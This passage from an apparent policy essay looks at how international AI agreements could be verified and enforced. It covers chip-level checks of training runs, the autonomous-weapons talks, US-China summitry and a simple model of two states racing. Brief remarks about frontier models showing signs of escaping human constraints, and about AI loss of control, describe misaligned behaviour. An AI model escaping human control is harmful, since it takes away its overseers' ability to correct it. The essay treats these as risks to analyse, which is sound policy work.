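If an outsider also gains 0.5 from its lead over each member, the gain from joining falls to 0.5*k* − 6.5, which is negative even when all nine others have joined. The last state gets 9 by staying out and 7 by joining, so a side payment of 3 would still persuade it. If its lead over each member were worth 1, no payment smaller than 6.5 would be enough. If the lead were worth more than 1, each new member would make staying out more attractive, reversing the trade clause's tipping effect.

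Scher and colleagues reject the assumption behind this example. They think that anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would probably lose control of it, so the supposed winner would die along with everyone else. A government convinced of this would stop without rewards or threats. A government that saw some risk of catastrophe but also a good chance of dominance would be harder to persuade. No loss of trade is likely to outweigh that prospect, which helps explain why their draft allows force as well as trade restrictions.

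American policy in late 2026 leaned toward seeking dominance. When BIS announced the rule on remote access, it called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" and promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American products. It said the restrictions on China were meant to protect national security, and it did not offer to lift them in return for Chinese restraint.

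## 2023–2026: Detection, stigma and reciprocity in AI

Trade restrictions would give members of an AI agreement little leverage over the United States or China. Trade had little to do with restraint in nuclear testing and landmine use, so detection, stigma and reciprocity might influence holdouts even where trade threats would not.

### What outsiders can see

Distant instruments record the shock waves from a nuclear explosion whether or not the tester has agreed to inspection. A large AI training run gives off no such signal. It occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, in a building that would look much the same from outside if the chips were answering customers' questions. But a run lasts long enough that other governments could in principle discover it before it finished, whereas they learn of a nuclear test only after it has happened.

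Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways of catching a violation by how much cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records, need little or none. Others require permission to enter data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. A few would work only if manufacturers built chips that could report their own location or use.

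| What leaves a trace | How an outsider could notice it | What the trace would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | What the chips inside are calculating |
| Electricity use | Grid records and heat visible from above | Whether the power goes to training a model or running one |
| Chip purchases | Sales, customs and financial records | Smuggled chips and chips that a country makes for itself |
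| Released models | Anyone can test them | Models that a developer or government keeps to itself |

Outside observation can show that a country has the means to break an agreement, but rarely that it is doing so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that some checks would miss large non-public uses of AI, such as disinformation farms and cyberattacks.

Restraint is just as hard to observe. In November 2026, the public learned of a training delay at Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Without spies, a rival government would have had to take his word for it.

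### What inspectors would need

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one way to check a training run. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the developer would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips, ask the developer which run produced them, and repeat short stretches of that run to check whether the recorded training leads from one fingerprint to the next. They would also track chip sales so that a developer could not train on undeclared chips.

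The scheme has practical problems. Two chips given the same calculation can produce slightly different results, so a small mismatch doesn't prove cheating. The training record would also contain a company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps a government's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies repeatability, the storage of sensitive data and tests for faked evidence as areas that need research.

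The same study identifies more than 20 mechanisms and groups them into six layers. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these mechanisms, but that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

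With several layers, no single one has to be very good. If each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only about 1.6 percent of the time. In practice the failures would often be related. A government that hid an entire data centre would defeat the chip features, the attached devices and probably the staff interviews.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also finds that many of the best technical solutions are not ready, but argues that inspectors with enough physical access could often substitute for them. Governments could therefore start with intrusive inspections and relax them as the technology improved. However, this would require the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites, and so far they have only discussed visits to nuclear ones.

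The nuclear network is a more encouraging precedent. Signatories built it and ran it for decades without a binding treaty, and several holdouts host stations. Governments could likewise develop and test AI inspection equipment together before they agree on any limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends starting early, especially on work that more money can't speed up. It also suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before.

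### How smaller runs could escape notice

An Nvidia H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A training run on 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, which would be very hard to hide. But training methods keep improving, and at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, about 410 of the same chips could get the same result in the same time five years later. They would draw less than 0.6 megawatts, less than a large hospital uses.

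A 1,000-tonne nuclear explosion releases as much energy now as it did in 1963, and the instruments that detect it have become more sensitive. But the training run needed to produce an AI model of a given capability shrinks as algorithms improve. A developer could also split a run among several sites, none of them conspicuous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better algorithms or distributed training could make verification much harder.

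This weakens a permanent ban on a fixed level of capability more than it weakens a limit on the largest training runs. Better methods also help a developer that uses 100,000 chips, so a country trying to get far ahead of its rivals would probably still want a huge data centre, and outsiders could notice one for years to come. They would increasingly miss a country or company that only wanted to reach a level others had already passed. If that level was dangerous, the agreement would fail.

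### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. The campaign to restrict these weapons is the closest parallel in AI to the landmine ban. It began in the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so supporting it committed governments to little. A similar resolution won 166 votes in 2024, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots gives a count of 163 for 2026 in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities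 are about as large as those for the yearly landmine resolution, and they have the same weakness as evidence, because a government can vote for a principle and go on building the weapon.

The CCW talks seemed to be making progress in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that in October a coalition of 50 states asked the CCW's review conference to approve strict terms for negotiations, under which an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year.

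The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. Any of the CCW's 128 members could block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text shrank during the last night. Supporters of a treaty agreed to replace "protocol" with "instrument", which might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

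Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide afterwards whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward. ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The head of an advocacy group said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

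### Where the main military powers stand

Russia argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States favoured voluntary norms. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate delay but said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The United States suggested taking five years to settle the terms of negotiations, so the practical difference may not have been large. Israel also opposed binding rules on a short timetable, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

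China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or a willingness to accept one, but this may restrict it little. In a 2018 position paper for the CCW, China defined autonomous weapons narrowly, as weapons that cannot be called off once launched, are indiscriminate in their effects and can learn in ways people did not expect, among other features. Armies have little use for such weapons, so China could accept a ban on them and still build drones that choose their own targets.

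India has been more openly reluctant. After voting against the 2023 resolution, it argued that the subject belonged in the CCW, where it has a veto. It took a similar view of nuclear testing in 1996, when it could block the text in one forum but was outvoted in another.

Counts of the treaty's supporters are also imprecise. Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states in a loose category that covers both those supporting a binding instrument and those "open to" one. France and Germany joined the October call for strict negotiating terms, yet Bot Mutiny's later summary lists them among states that resisted new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have changed their position during the week, or the reporting may have simplified their position.

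The supporters could now do what Canada did after the disappointing CCW outcome of 1996 and negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers. Løvold thinks they will have to. Such a treaty might make joint operations awkward for a country that stayed out but had allies in it, as the mine ban did for the United States. It would have more trouble than the mine ban in creating stigma, because mines are easy to identify, while the same drone can attack with or without a person choosing the target and the wreckage may not show which happened. A government accused of using an autonomous weapon could say that an operator had approved the strike.

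A private understanding between the two largest AI powers has the same difficulty. On 20 November, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

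"Involved" could mean very little. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian cited reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. Each officer would have six minutes per target if 100 shared that work, but 36 seconds if ten did. Both arrangements would involve humans, and no outsider could tell which one an army was using.

### What would people condemn in frontier AI?

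Richard Price argued that campaigners made landmines shameful by connecting them with taboos people already held. It isn't obvious what act campaigners would attach the taboo to for the most advanced general-purpose models. Training a model above a certain size is easy to define, but crossing that threshold hurts no one at the time, and few people would feel that it marked a moral difference. Releasing a model without testing it sounds more like negligence, which might damage a company without shaming a government.

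The more promising candidate is giving up human control. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control" at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among Amodei's proposals a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. The public could understand and dislike the phrase "letting AI build the next AI unsupervised." But AI already helps developers with their research, and the share of the work that people do can fall gradually, so there may never be a day when a company plainly crosses the line.

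AI also lacks a single class of victims, which is a problem, although nuclear testing suggests that it can be overcome. By the 1990s most nuclear tests were underground and injured few people directly, but they were discrete events that anyone could count, and they were connected with a weapon that people already feared. Mines had survivors who could describe what had happened to them, and some of them led the campaign. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) lists the risks of AI as loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A person who loses a job to AI has little in common with a hospital whose computers are attacked, and a future loss of control has no victims yet.

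Frontier AI also has benefits that landmines never did. In the same essay, which argues for slowing down, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Generals could defend mines only as protection for their soldiers, but a government that refuses to slow AI can say it is trying to cure cancer, and millions of voters who use AI every day may believe it. A serious accident could change opinion quickly, much as the ozone hole did, but the result would depend on whether people blamed AI in general or the company responsible.

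### Rivalry or a shared accident

Governments might hold back for fear of what a rival would do with powerful AI, or for fear that anyone's AI could escape control and harm them all. These two fears affect a treaty differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how a state that is careful alone weakens its own industry and may still suffer harm from another country's systems.

Suppose two states can each race to build very powerful AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains a lead. If either races, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100 instead. If both hold back, each gets 0.

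When the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so a state races even if it is sure the other will hold back. At 20 percent, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so each state prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other races anyway, holding back is worth −28 and joining the race is worth −20, so a state that suspects the other of cheating will race too.

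| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | A state holds back if it thinks the chance of secret racing by its rival is below |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | No level is low enough |
| 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 60 percent |
| 50 percent | 90 percent |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Governments that think the danger is slight won't agree to stop, however good the inspectors are. Those that think it is moderate need very good detection before they agree, and those that think it is severe need much less. The example is too optimistic if two states disagree about the risk, or if each thinks its own engineers are careful and only the other's are reckless.

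Both governments have shown some sign of fearing a shared accident. At the September summit they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News calls it a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, according to Mills. A government would have little reason to want notice of a rival's accident unless it thought the damage might spread.

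China's official language then became stronger. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The party rarely lets the journal contradict its line, so the essay is better evidence of the party's view than a Chinese academic's opinion. But it is only an essay, and China hasn't offered to stop training any AI models.

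The evidence from Washington points more towards rivalry. Trump said in September that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", and his trade representative reported no new AI developments from the summit. Bessent mentioned the understanding on military decisions while the two countries were competing for AI supremacy.

In 1993 Clinton and Yeltsin each said publicly how a rival's nuclear test would affect their own moratorium. Neither Trump nor Xi is known to have named anything his country would forgo in AI if the other did the same. Until one does, their talks are evidence of concern but not of reciprocity.

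### Would a freeze suit the leaders?

The test ban was easier for the United States to live with because it had already tested far more than anyone else. Some of the loudest calls to slow AI have likewise come from inside the companies that lead the field. In an open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

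In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access, and let the government block risky training. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were trying to write rules that would protect them from competition.

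Karpf favours regulation but distrusts Amodei as its author, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could be sincere and still propose rules that suit his company. American officials had both sincere and self-interested motives for the test ban, and this did not make the ban less useful.

However, the comparison fails because the American lead in AI is much smaller than its lead in nuclear testing was. The United States could stop testing in 1992 without fearing that China would soon match its thousand tests. In November, Raschka found a 64-day lead over Chinese open-weight models, which a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up if Chinese developers kept working. Unreleased American models may be further ahead, but a slowdown would protect the American lead only if China joined it.

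China would then be agreeing to stay behind. It accepted the test ban on those terms, but only after a last series of tests. It is hard to say what an AI developer would need to finish before it could stop in the same way, because a model loses much of its value once a better one appears, whereas a working warhead keeps working whatever a rival builds. Governments that announced a limit in advance would also give every developer a reason to train the largest model it could before the deadline, much as France and China hurried to test in 1995 and 1996.

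Amodei's evaluators could still be useful to a treaty. They would work inside a company and see what it trains, which is close to the access foreign inspectors would want, and a law that put them there would let governments find out whether the arrangement works. China would have little reason to trust American evaluators' reports, but the United States could offer access to its companies as part of a bargain much more easily if some outsiders already had it.

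### The arms-control comparison and its critics

Matthijs Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Second, organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. Third, he expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise in complicated systems even when everyone does their job, so he thinks assurances of human control are largely inadequate. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if Trump and Xi both kept to their understanding.

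The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* somewhat resemble the expert groups Maas describes. But they addressed their letter to the American government, and experts have more influence on a treaty when each side's government hears the same advice from its own experts.

Other scholars think weapons are the wrong comparison. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine, a technology with too many uses to be treated as a single weapon. This is a good argument against trying to ban AI, but a weaker one against limiting the largest training runs, because frontier models, unlike small engines, need chips that only a few companies can supply.

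In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the difficulty of controlling a technology through arms agreements depends on how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, and if the technology is also widespread, they will see a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. Large nuclear tests posed little of either problem, because few people wanted them for anything except weapons, and instruments could record them from another continent.

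AI does badly on both. The same chips can train a medical model or a weapon, and an inspector who could tell which one a company was training might also learn how its best product works. Shavit's scheme and the attached monitoring devices are meant to confirm that a developer obeyed a rule without revealing how its model works. No one has yet tried them against a government determined to cheat.
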